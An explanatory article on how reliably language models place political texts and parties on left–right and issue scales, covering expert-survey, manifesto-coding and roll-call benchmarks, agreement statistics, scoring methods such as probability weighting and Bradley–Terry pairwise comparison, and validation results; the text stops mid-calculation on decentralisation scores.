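# How reliably language models classify ideological position, and what their classifications change

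## What is being measured when a model scores a text's ideology?

Political scientists describe parties, politicians and documents by their ideological position, which is where they stand on a political dimension, usually from left to right. For decades, academics judged these positions in surveys, or trained readers worked through party manifestos line by line. Researchers, auditors and AI developers now often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this. The scores are used in published studies and to test and train other models.

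In the simplest version of the task, a researcher asks a model to place a sentence on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The sentence might be the Liberal Democrats' promise, in their 2019 UK manifesto, of an independent review of how to set a genuine living wage in every sector. If one model returns 4 and another returns 3, nobody can look up which is nearer the truth, because party positions "cannot be observed directly" (Bakker, de Vries and colleagues, 2012, *Measuring party positions in Europe*). Researchers infer these positions from what parties publish, say and vote for, or from the judgement of people who follow them closely.

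Benoit (2011), in *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, presents this inference as a chain. An author holds a position that nobody else can see and writes a text, but could have written a different one from the same position. A reader then turns the text into codes or numbers, and another reader might have chosen others. Chance enters at both steps. The model's 4 comes at the end of that chain, as does any human reading of the same sentence. Checking a score therefore means comparing one estimate with another. The benchmark, a human or behavioural measure, has its own errors and may measure something slightly different.

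### The benchmarks

In an expert survey, country specialists place parties on scales that the organisers define. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey has done this across Europe since 1999. Academics rate each party's "overall ideology" from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right) and answer separate questions on economic policy and on a social dimension that runs from libertarian to traditional or authoritarian. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) report the latest wave in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, with answers from 609 political scientists on 279 parties in 31 countries. They note that research on language models still uses the survey as its standard benchmark.

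An expert scoring a party can draw on anything they know about it, including its manifesto, its campaign and its conduct in parliament. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, point out that the survey tells respondents to use their overall knowledge of a party, of which the manifesto is at most one part. The survey therefore measures the party's reputation among specialists. If a party with a radical record publishes a bland manifesto, experts might give the party a 9, while a careful reader of the manifesto alone would give it a 6. A model that returns 6 has read the text well, but it will appear to be off by three points when compared with the expert score.

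The Manifesto Project starts from the document instead. Its trained coders split each manifesto into statements, sometimes several to a sentence. In a New Zealand example that Benoit sets his students, one sentence about joblessness, full employment and the dignity of labour contains three statements. A coder then assigns each statement to one of 56 policy categories. The project's left–right index takes the percentage of statements in thirteen right-wing categories and subtracts the percentage in thirteen left-wing ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A manifesto with 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing statements out of 100 scores 20, but adding 100 statements that belong to neither side lowers the score to 10, even though the right-wing and left-wing statements haven't changed. Many researchers therefore prefer the logarithm of the ratio of right-wing to left-wing statements, which such additions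 do not affect.

Roll-call scores are based on legislators' recorded votes, not on what they say or write. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's method, NOMINATE, places legislators who vote together close to each other and those who vote against each other far apart. It infers a dimension from the votes, and the analyst has to decide afterwards that this dimension is left–right. A vote may also reflect party discipline or a bargain as much as conviction.

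Crowd ratings replace the specialist with many ordinary readers. In *Crowd-Sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2015) took 18,263 sentences from British manifestos and paid online workers to say whether each concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then to rate the policy sentences on a five-point scale. Individual workers make many mistakes, but the mistakes cancel out in the average as long as the workers do not all lean the same way. Overall, the crowd's scores were close to those of experts who did the same task, though not in every case. In the study's supplement, *Crowd-sourced coding of political texts*, the 1987 Conservative manifesto has an economic score of 1.21 from the experts and 1.07 from the crowd, where positive numbers mean right-wing or conservative. On social policy, the experts rated it conservative, at 0.78, while the crowd rated it centrist,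 at −0.05.

Party membership is the easiest benchmark to use because it is public record. A speech by a Republican is labeled right, and one by a Democrat is labeled left. These labels are very coarse because a party's most moderate and most radical members get the same one, so a model can score perfectly without being able to tell them apart.

*How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2021) compared expert placements, manifesto codes and the self-placements of members of parliament for 131 parties in 17 EU countries. On left–right, the experts and the politicians agreed more closely with each other than with the manifesto codes, which sat too near the centre. Coding error is one likely cause, because almost any mistake in coding a text near the end of a scale moves it inward. But the experts and the politicians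 were also both judging something broader than a document, which would by itself bring their answers closer together. A model may therefore match the survey better than the manifesto codes simply because it was given the survey's question.

### How far human judges agree

For the 2010 Chapel Hill wave, the organisers approached 1,044 experts and about a third responded. Bakker and colleagues report the standard deviation of their placements, which is roughly how far a typical expert is from the average for a party. On the general left–right scale, it was 0.69 points for French parties, 0.89 for German ones and 1.67 for Bulgarian ones. A model that places a German party 0.9 points from the experts' average has therefore done about as well as one German expert. The average is much more precise than any one expert's placement, and with 18 German experts its standard error is about 0.2 points.

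Experts agree less on other dimensions. The appendix to *When Experts Disagree* (2018) rates their agreement about each party on each issue from 0 to 1, where 0 means that their answers vary as much as they would with no agreement. On the assumption that people who guess tend to pick the middle of the scale, parties average 0.55, and in 10 to 17 per cent of cases there is no agreement. Experts easily place Germany's Die Linke on left–right and redistribution, for example, but hardly agree about its position on multiculturalism or the environment.

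The record of manifesto coding is worse. Nearly every manifesto is coded only once, by one person, so the published data contain no second coding for comparison. For *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to recode sample manifestos and compared the results with the project's own "gold standard" codings. They judged misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and advised the project to simplify its scheme considerably. In one set of tests reported in Benoit's slides, the project's master coding had a left–right score of 25.2, while the median tester's score was 5.96. Coders also disagreed on the number of statements in a text, with a standard deviation of 19 for a text of well over a hundred statements.

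Defenders of the data dispute how much this matters. McDonald and Budge argue in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)* that the estimates have proved robust and valid in a wide range of research. They also argue that, of two earlier assessments of the estimates' random error, one strongly overstated the data's reliability and the other understated it. I think a good part of the dispute depends on what the data are used for.

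Random errors partly cancel when a study pools hundreds of manifestos, but not when it examines only one. A tendency to score texts too close to the centre does not cancel in either case.

### Text scaling before language models

Human coding is also slow. The Manifesto Project has taken decades to label more than three million sentences. Text scaling, which estimates a numerical position from text, began as a faster alternative, and its early methods counted words. Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry published in 2003, needs reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows. It scores each word by the reference texts it appears in, then averages the scores of the words in a new text. Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that a party's hidden position drives how often the party uses each word, and finds the positions that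 best fit the counts. However, the researcher can't tell from the counts alone which end of the resulting scale is left. In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) ran 17 scaling methods on German and American texts, and for some of the methods least sensitive to their settings, between 19 and 53 per cent of runs reversed left and right. Later methods used topics, then word embeddings (lists of numbers that put words with similar uses close together), and then language models.

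More fundamentally, word counts ignore what a sentence means. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues compare the living-wage promise with the line in *Das Kapital* that likens capital to a vampire feeding on living labour. Both sentences side with workers, and any reader can see which is further left, but a tally of words gives little evidence of the difference. Language models can detect it, which is the main reason for using them to score ideology.

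### Reliability, validity and the statistics of agreement

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree, and validity is how far a measurement captures what the researcher wants to measure. Benoit shows that a procedure can be reliable without being valid, using the example of one that assigns every statement to "Economic growth: positive". Repeating it would give identical but worthless results. Poor reliability also limits what any validity check can show. If only 80 per cent of the variation in a benchmark reflects real differences between texts, even a flawless model's scores will correlate with it at about 0.89, the square root of 0.8.

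Correlation, usually Pearson's r, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. For n texts with scores A and B:

r = 1/(n − 1) × the sum of [(A − mean of A) / SD of A] × [(B − mean of B) / SD of B]

It runs from −1 to 1. Because the formula subtracts each rater's own mean, a rater who places everything too far right loses nothing by it. Mean absolute error does register that mistake. It is the average gap between the two scores, in points of the scale:

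MAE = 1/n × the sum of |A − B|

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Benoit's example, two coders mark ten articles yes or no and agree on six. Most of the answers are no, so the same answers assigned at random would differ on only 4.42 articles on average, close to the actual 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4.42, or just under 0.10. For numerical scores, alpha uses squared differences, so small disagreements lower it less than large ones.

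These statistics can differ greatly for the same scores. Suppose experts place three texts at 2, 5 and 8, a model places them at 4, 7 and 10, and the scale is divided into equal thirds at 3.33 and 6.67.

| Text | Experts | Model | Experts' category | Model's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | Left | Centre |
| B | 5 | 7 | Centre | Right |
| C | 8 | 10 | Right | Right |

The correlation is exactly 1, the mean absolute error is 2 points, and alpha for the numerical scores is 0.76. Yet two of the three texts have changed category, and alpha for the categories is 0.09, barely above chance. Three texts are far too few for a serious estimate, but a constant shift also lowers category agreement in a large sample if many texts lie near the boundaries. The shift doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to rank the texts, but one who wants to count the right-wing texts finds two where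 the experts found one.

Human experts distort scales in the same way, though less. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (2025), de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues used surveys in which experts on 48 countries placed the same three short descriptions of invented parties. Since the descriptions were identical, systematic differences in the answers pointed to the experts. The study models each placement as

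placement = shift + stretch × true position + error

where the shift moves every party left or right and the stretch spreads the parties out or squeezes them together. The model in the table has a shift of 2 and a stretch of 1. Among the real experts, North Americans placed parties too far left by about 17 per cent of the standard deviation of party positions, and Latin Americans too far right by about 11 per cent. Raw and corrected positions correlate at 0.992. Even so, some individual parties moved by a meaningful amount, and a correlation that high would give no hint of it.

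In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place parties in the Middle East and North Africa, a region that the usual expert surveys and manifesto collections barely cover. The models agreed closely (alpha = 0.86). Gara treats this as evidence of reliability but not of validity, because models trained on overlapping text may share a mistake that no statistic computed from their scores alone could reveal. An early pilot gives this concern some support, since having one model rescore the same positions from cited documents changed the placements more than switching models did.

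## How does a model turn a text into a position score?

Researchers have several ways to get a position out of a language model. The simplest is direct scoring, which asks for the number itself:

> Where does this sentence stand on economic policy, from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right)? Reply with one number, or NA if it is not about economic policy.

The model scores each sentence in a separate call that doesn't include the others. To place a whole manifesto, researchers average the sentence scores, as Le Mens and Gallego (2023) did in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, or have the model summarise the document and score the summary. The NA option is for sentences with no political content, but models don't always use it. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), which collected direct scores from 22 models, some gave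 a political position to statements such as "I agree".

Direct scoring assumes that a 3 means the same thing every time, although the prompt doesn't define how a 3 differs from a 4. Models also use some numbers disproportionately often. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the answers piled up on a few values, a pattern called heaping. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to pick multiples of 5 or 10. Their training text may be one reason, since "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" in one large training corpus. Heaping hides the differences between texts that get the same score. Each model also heaps on different values, so the models agreed with one another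 moderately at best.

### Weighting by probability

Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Direct scoring usually keeps only the likeliest number. A probability-weighted score uses all the numbers k on the scale:

score = sum of [P(k) × k] / sum of P(k)

The division removes any probability the model gave to tokens outside the scale. The prompt stays the same, except that researchers often use a scale from 1 to 9 because some models split "10" into two tokens.

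Suppose a model's most likely answer is 4 for both a pledge on rents and a pledge on pensions, each with a probability of 0.5. Direct scoring would give both pledges a 4, but weighting the answers by their probabilities gives different scores. For rents, the model also gives a probability of 0.2 to both 3 and 6, so the weighted score is (0.6 + 2.0 + 1.2) / 0.9, or 4.2. For pensions, it also gives 0.4 to 5, so the weighted score is (2.0 + 2.0) / 0.9, or 4.4.

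Weighting the numbers by their probabilities assumes that the spread of probabilities reflects something about the text. If a model puts almost all the probability on one number, as Llama 3.3 70B did, weighting changes almost nothing. Researchers also need access to the probabilities, which many providers restrict. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, report that OpenAI returns probabilities for only the five most likely tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before answering. On a nine-point scale, at least four numbers therefore have no returned probability. Anthropic returns no probabilities for its models.

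Even when a model does return probabilities, they may be too close to 0 or 1 to help much. When GPT-6 Luna compared pairs of European parties, 74 per cent of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026, avoids the access problem by returning a probability for every answer the researcher lists, instead of text.

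### Turning labels into a scale

A researcher can also ask for a category:

> Is this sentence left-wing, right-wing or neutral on economic policy? Reply with one label.

Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, used prompts of this kind with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences from British manifestos. He then counted each manifesto's right-wing labels (R) and left-wing labels (L) and calculated its position:

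position = log[(R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)]

A manifesto with 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing sentences scores log(30.5 / 10.5), or 1.07. Reversing the counts gives −1.07, and equal counts give 0. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the formula working when a manifesto has no sentences on one side. It also pulls the scores of short texts towards zero, so a manifesto with three right-wing sentences and one left-wing sentence scores only 0.85, despite having the same 3:1 ratio.

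The formula gives every label equal weight. A promise to nationalise the banks and a promise to raise a benefit by a pound each add one to L, so the score measures how one-sided a manifesto is, which is not quite the same as how radical it is. Labelling errors push the score towards the centre, whether a model or a human coder makes them. If the model gives the opposite label to a tenth of the sentences on each side, counts of 30 and 10 become 28 and 12, and the score falls from 1.07 to 0.82.

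### Pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison avoids numbers and fixed categories altogether:

> Which of these texts is further right on economic policy, Text 1 or Text 2? Reply with 1 or 2.

A statistical model then turns many such answers into a scale. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every text or actor a position and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between them. If B's position is b and A's is a, then

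P(B comes out further right than A) = exp(b) / [exp(a) + exp(b)]

Put another way, the logarithm of the odds equals b − a.

Suppose a model compares each pair among three parties 40 times, 20 times in each order, with these results:

| Pair | Times the second party came out further right | Odds | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 of 40 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| B and C | 28 of 40 | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
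| A and C | 35 of 40 | 7 to 1 | 1.95 |

Only the gaps between positions matter, so the researcher can set A's position to 0. B is then at 1.10 and C at 1.10 + 0.85, or 1.95, which matches the direct comparison of A and C. Real answers rarely fit this neatly, so software finds the positions that make the observed answers most probable.

The distances in this example come entirely from the model's inconsistency. If it had put C ahead of B and B ahead of A all 40 times, the order would be clear but no finite positions would fit best, because moving the parties further apart would always improve the fit. Software deals with this by penalising extreme positions. A large Bradley–Terry gap therefore means the model reliably tells two texts apart. Two parties with modest but clearly stated differences could be placed further apart than two parties whose larger differences are harder to read.

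The order and labels of the two texts can also affect the answer. In one example from Licht and colleagues, a model chose a text with a probability of 0.996. When they swapped only the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2", its probability for the same text fell to 0.30. They therefore ran every pair in all four combinations of order and labels and averaged the results, which gave 0.69 for this pair. Newer models have the problem too. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that when they reversed the order of pairs of survey answers, JEV changed its choice in 8.8 per cent of cases, and it had been unsure about nearly all of those pairs. GPT-6 Luna chose the second-listed party more often than expert placements would imply.

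Pairwise comparisons are also useful for checking direct scores. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* asked people which of two statements was further left or right, so they never had to decide what a score such as 7 means. It converted each model's scores into implied comparisons and fitted Bradley–Terry scales to both sets of comparisons.

### Concept-guided comparison

Tweets are hard to place on a scale because they contain few words. Wordfish requires a large body of text, and fine-tuned classifiers usually require thousands of labelled examples. In *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023) developed a method for such cases to measure how much aversion to Republicans or Democrats a tweet expressed. Aversion to a party is related to ideology but distinct from it.

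The researcher first breaks the concept into questions, much as a codebook does for human coders. For aversion to Republicans, GPT-3.5 answered four questions about each tweet in turn:

1. What does the tweet say, in summary?
2. Does it focus mainly on Republicans or on Democrats?
3. Does it express dislike, distrust, blame or criticism of that party?
4. Going by the previous answer, does it express any of these towards Republicans?

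The tweet and the four answers together form a "concept-specific breakdown". GPT-3.5 compared pairs of breakdowns and chose the one with more aversion. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a scale, counting a tie as half a win for each tweet. The study used 10,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 tweets.

Three people separately marked whether each tweet expressed aversion. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the tweets correlated with the number of people who marked each one as expressing it.

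| Method | Aversion to Republicans | Aversion to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Wordfish on the tweets | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Wordfish on the breakdowns | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Pairwise comparison of the tweets | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pairwise comparison of the breakdowns | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement over Wordfish came from having a language model compare the tweets, and the breakdowns added less. Splitting the scores at the mean sorted tweets into two classes about as well as a model fine-tuned on 3,000 labelled tweets did. The researchers labelled only 200 tweets, which they used to develop the questions.

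The method assumes that the questions capture the concept and that the model answers them correctly. If GPT-3.5 misidentifies the target of a sarcastic tweet, the error carries into every comparison involving that tweet. Wu and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and had not yet examined how much the comparisons changed with repetition or rewording.

### Fine-tuning a small model

A fine-tuned model needs labelled examples instead of a prompt. An example might be two texts and a record of which one people judged further right. The model gives each text a score, and training adjusts the model until the text judged further right tends to get the higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula is used to measure the error. Once trained, the model scores texts one at a time, without further comparisons. AI developers use the same method to train reward models, which score chatbot answers.

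Researchers can also fine-tune a model on labelled texts. Ncib fine-tuned three small models on 1,000 labelled manifesto sentences, and the positions they gave manifestos had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with expert positions. GPT-4o reached 0.97 without training on the task. A fine-tuned model may do badly on texts that differ from the labelled ones, for example if it is trained on British manifestos and then used on American tweets.

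### Which procedure comes closest to human judgment?

Licht and colleagues compared these approaches, apart from the label formula and the concept-guided method, on three sets of American texts. Earlier researchers had paid trained online workers to compare the texts in pairs:

- 334 survey answers about immigration, compared on how much fear or worry they express
- 935 advertisements from the 2008 Senate elections, compared on how negative they are about the candidates
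- 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, compared on how far the speaker is grandstanding as opposed to seeking information

The benchmark was a Bradley–Terry scale fitted to the workers' choices. The prompted models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, all released in 2024, with GPT-4o as a check on the advertisements. Each ran both without examples and with five worked examples in the prompt.

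Pairwise comparison did better than plain direct scoring, but weighting the direct scores by probability made them as good as or better than pairwise comparison at ranking texts. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples and for DeBERTa-v3-large, a far smaller model fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs. In each cell, the first number is the rank correlation with the human scale (higher is better), and the second is the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 (lower is better), which penalises large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does.

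| Task | Pairwise comparison | Probability-weighted scores | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear about immigration | 0.84; 0.16 | 0.87; 0.20 | 0.89; 0.19 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87; 0.19 | 0.92; 0.17 | 0.89; 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56; 0.19 | 0.66; 0.29 | 0.73; 0.22 |

Among the prompted methods, weighted scores ranked the texts best on all three tasks. But pairwise comparison had the smaller error on two of them, so the choice depends on whether a study needs the order of the texts or the distances between them. The benchmark may favour pairwise comparison on distance, because the benchmark is also a Bradley–Terry scale. The fine-tuned model did especially well on grandstanding, where 500 training pairs were enough to match the best prompted ranking.

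The human scale also has flaws. The researchers picked 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen's scores and the human scale ordered in opposite ways. They asked four people, including two of the study's authors, to judge the pairs without knowing which method had produced which order. A majority preferred Qwen's order for 41 pairs and the human scale's order for one. The other 18 pairs had a tie or no valid majority.

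None of the three tasks measures left–right position, so the results are only indirect evidence about ideology. They do undermine a common argument for pairwise comparison, that people judge texts more reliably by comparing them than by rating them. The language models in this study showed no such advantage once the researchers used the probabilities. When a provider withholds the probabilities, however, the study favours pairs over plain direct scores.

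### Costs, and scores from separate runs

The table assumes 1,000 short texts and one call per question.

| Procedure | Model calls | Can scores from separate runs be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 1,000 | Yes, with the same model, prompt and scale |
| Probability-weighted scores | 1,000, with access to probabilities | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Labels | 1,000 for each sentence per text | Yes, on the same conditions |
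| Pairwise comparison | 20,000 at 20 pairs per text; 499,500 for every pair | Only if the runs share some texts |
| Concept-guided comparison | About 44,000 at 20 pairs per text | Only if the runs share some texts |
| Fine-tuned small model | None, after training on 1,000 or more labelled pairs | Yes, with the same trained model |

The concept-guided figure is high because Wu and colleagues used four calls to break down each tweet and two for each comparison, one to compare the tweets and one to extract the answer. Asking about every pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. Still, cost matters much less than it used to. At the prices Denney and DiGiuseppe paid for GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, 20,000 comparisons of short survey answers cost about 24 cents. Long documents cost more because every prompt contains two of them.

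Direct scores from separate runs share a scale, but they can also share the same errors. Attia and Chudziak (*Knowing Which, Not How Much*, 2026) gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, only the names of Japanese and South Korean parties and asked how much each party's manifesto emphasised various issues. The models were much better at picking the party that emphasised an issue most than at assigning a party to one of four levels of emphasis. Giving the same answer every time would have beaten them on the second task, and the levels they chose were usually too high. If models behave similarly when they score texts, their rankings deserve more trust than their scores.

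Pairwise scores from different runs don't share a scale. If the scores in the earlier example are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, parties A, B and C stand at 0, 5.6 and 10. If a second run adds a party D that beats C by odds of 3 to 1, D scores 10, C drops from 10 to 6.4 and B drops from 5.6 to 3.6, although no party has changed its views. To compare the runs, a researcher has to include some of the same texts in both and fit all the answers together. De la Cerda and colleagues used invented parties for the same purpose, describing them to experts in 48 countries.

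## How closely do the scores match those of expert coders?

Language models' scores usually correlate with the benchmark at about 0.9 for whole manifestos and for politicians who have posted a lot. Agreement is much weaker for single sentences and single posts. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2020 and early 2025, which their makers have since replaced, so some of the errors have probably shrunk. But a better model can't remove disagreement that comes from the benchmark or the text itself.

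### Scoring sentences and averaging

Le Mens and Gallego tried direct scoring and averaging on four sets of texts, using scales from 0 to 100. They tested the largest models available at the end of May 2024, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and some smaller ones.

| Texts | Scale | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of the US Congress | Left to right | Average of about 20 ratings per tweet by US residents |
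| 98 US senators, 100 tweets each | Left to right | Roll-call votes |
| 18 British manifestos, 1987 to 2010 | Left to right on economic policy, liberal to conservative on social policy | Political scientists' ratings of the same sentences |
| 36 speeches in the European Parliament, in 10 languages | Against or for coal subsidies | Crowd ratings of six translations of each speech |

The best models' scores correlated at above 0.90 with expert coding, with crowd ratings and with votes. The result for senators is the most striking because the benchmark, their votes, doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the tweets. The average score of 100 tweets tracked how a senator voted, even among senators of the same party. For the speeches, which were about how soon to end state aid for uncompetitive coal mines, the models read each sentence in its original language, with English instructions that explained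 the debate.

Only the first task tests scores for individual texts. The table shows how closely some of the models' scores correlate with the crowd's average. It also includes BERT, a small older model that Le Mens and Gallego fine-tuned on about a million tweets to predict the party of a tweet's author.

| Model | Tweets scored | All tweets | Democrats' tweets | Republicans' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
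| GPT-4o | 557 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 614 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 893 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 840 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 899 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

These models' results are not directly comparable because the models scored different sets of tweets. GPT-4o returned NA for 342 of the 899 tweets, so its 0.92 covers only the ones it judged political enough to score. Those NAs were reasonable, since human raters also chose "not applicable" far more often for the same tweets. But a researcher who needs a score for every tweet can't expect 0.92. Llama 3 8B scored nearly all of them, which is a harder task, and its 0.80 doesn't reflect that difference.

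Models also improved quickly. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, had a correlation of 0.18 on the same tweets, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, released a year later, reached 0.80.

Some of the agreement on manifestos may arise because the models, like the experts, rated sentences one by one. When Le Mens and Gallego put a whole manifesto into one prompt instead, the overall correlation held up for economic policy but fell for social policy, and the correlation within parties fell for both. They suspect that two methods agree more when both split a text into pieces of the same size. For senators, putting all 100 tweets into one prompt made no significant difference.

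Two other studies used the same 18 manifestos. Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025), in *How to train your stochastic parrot*, had GPT-3, a model from 2020, sort the sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither. They scored each sentence as the model's probability that it was conservative minus its probability that it was liberal, and averaged the scores. The correlation with the experts was 0.92 on economic policy and 0.80 on social policy. When they asked GPT-4 for a number directly, it did little or no better. Ncib's 0.97 for GPT-4o on economic policy also comes from these manifestos. The three studies support each other less than they seem to, because they all depend on three parties in one country over six elections.

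### Summarising manifestos before scoring them

Benoit and colleagues covered much more ground, with 235 manifestos in 21 languages from elections across Europe between 1989 and 2019. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and worked in two stages:

1. Each model read the manifesto in its original language and wrote an English summary, of 300 to 400 words, of its position on one issue. Three models and six issues gave 18 summaries per manifesto.
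2. Each model then scored all three summaries for an issue from 1 to 7, using a written description of every point on the scale, or returned NA if the summary had no clear position.

The second stage gave nine scores for each issue in each manifesto. Benoit and colleagues ran it twice, once without examples and once with three scored examples in the prompt, and averaged the 18 scores. The exercise produced 25,380 scores in total, including NAs.

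The summaries are there because a 150-page manifesto may deal with an issue in a sentence or two. In early trials, scoring the full text gave substantially worse results and far more NAs, many of which were probably failures to find the relevant passage. The summaries also let a researcher who can't read Estonian check what the score was based on.

The benchmark was the average placement in expert surveys from around the same elections, mostly Chapel Hill waves. To estimate how high a correlation one could reasonably expect, Benoit and colleagues took an earlier survey with large panels, randomly split each country's experts into two groups, and correlated the groups' averages, repeating this 1,000 times. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last is calculated from the second, as explained below.

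| Issue | Models and experts | Half the experts and the other half | Highest possible correlation with the full panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Social and lifestyle issues | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| European integration | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

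In the other of the study's two runs, the correlations for the environment and decentralisation were lower still, at 0.76 and 0.40.

Benoit and colleagues treat the split-panel correlation as an upper bound, and conclude that on most issues the models are at or near it. It's not really an upper bound, and the models exceed it on two of the six issues. Half a panel is noisier than a full one, and correlating two halves counts that noise twice. The standard correction, which Le Mens and Gallego applied to their own benchmarks, estimates the reliability of the full panel from the correlation r between its halves:

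reliability of the full panel = 2r / (1 + r)

For taxes and public services this gives 1.76 / 1.88, or 0.94. A perfect measure of what the experts were judging would correlate with the full panel at the square root of 0.94, or 0.97. This assumes that experts err independently, and the true figures are slightly lower for the later surveys, which had fewer experts per party. Even so, 0.87 leaves much room for improvement. It is fairer to say that the models agree with a panel of experts about as well as two small panels agree with each other, which is still impressive for a method that costs so little.

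These correlations can't show that models can locate positions "Better Than Experts", as Benoit and colleagues put it in a heading in their summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*. The experts' scores are the standard here, so any difference between a model and the experts counts as the model's mistake.

The correlations also leave out manifestos for which no model returned a score, and many of the averages use fewer than 18 scores. On immigration, 31 per cent of the individual scores were missing, and on social issues 28 per cent. GPT-4o's summaries led to the fewest gaps, because when a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's general outlook. Claude and Gemini more often wrote only that the manifesto didn't mention it. A researcher who wants few gaps may prefer GPT-4o's summaries, but some of the scores based on them are guesses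 from the party's overall ideology rather than readings of a policy.

### The test on coalition agreements

The theory of coalition government provides a test that doesn't use experts as the standard. Parties that form a government publish a policy agreement, and its position should fall somewhere between theirs. For example, if one party wants taxes at 3 on the scale and its partner wants them at 5, they shouldn't agree on 6, because both would prefer 5.

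Benoit and colleagues scored 23 coalition agreements with the same pipeline and counted how often this held. They then repeated the count using positions calculated from the labels that human coders had given both the manifestos and the agreements under the Manifesto Project's scheme.

| Issue | Share inside the range, models | Share inside the range, human coding |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.76 | 0.36 |
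| Social and lifestyle issues | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| European integration | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Environment | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Decentralisation | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.38 |

If all the positions were random numbers, the coalition agreement would fall between two parties a third of the time and between the outermost of three parties half the time. With k parties, the chance is (k − 1) / (k + 1). The human-coded positions therefore did little better than chance, and on immigration and the environment they did worse. The models did clearly better on taxes, social issues and the environment, but their results for immigration and European integration are not far above the one half expected by chance for a three-party coalition.

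The test covers 23 agreements, and fewer on some issues because of missing scores, so one or two coalitions can change a figure noticeably. Parties also sometimes promise things that no government could carry out, so a position outside the range isn't always an error. But both methods face that problem, and the gap between them is large, so the test is good evidence that the models' scores are better than scores built by counting labelled sentences. It doesn't compare the models with country specialists, who never placed the agreements.

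### Why decentralisation came out worse

The experts placed parties across the whole decentralisation scale, from those that want to hand power to the regions to those that want to keep it at the centre. But Benoit and colleagues found that nearly all the manifestos favour some decentralisation. The Manifesto Project's human coders, working independently of the models, had also found hardly any statements against it in the same documents. Few parties seem to want to campaign on taking power away from local government.

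The experts draw on everything they know about a party, and may have seen it block regional reforms or cut local budgets. A model given only the manifestos has to score parties that all sound alike. The problem is milder on the environment, where most manifestos are greener than the experts judge the parties to be.

Noise explains part of the low correlation, since small differences between manifestos are harder to measure than large ones. Krippendorff's alpha between the models was 0.57 on decentralisation and about 0.9 on the first four issues in the table. But noise can't explain all of it. When two measures capture the same thing with independent errors, their correlation should be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The models' averages from two runs correlated at 0.69, and the full expert panel's reliability is about 0.88, which gives

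√(0.69 × 0.88) = 0.78

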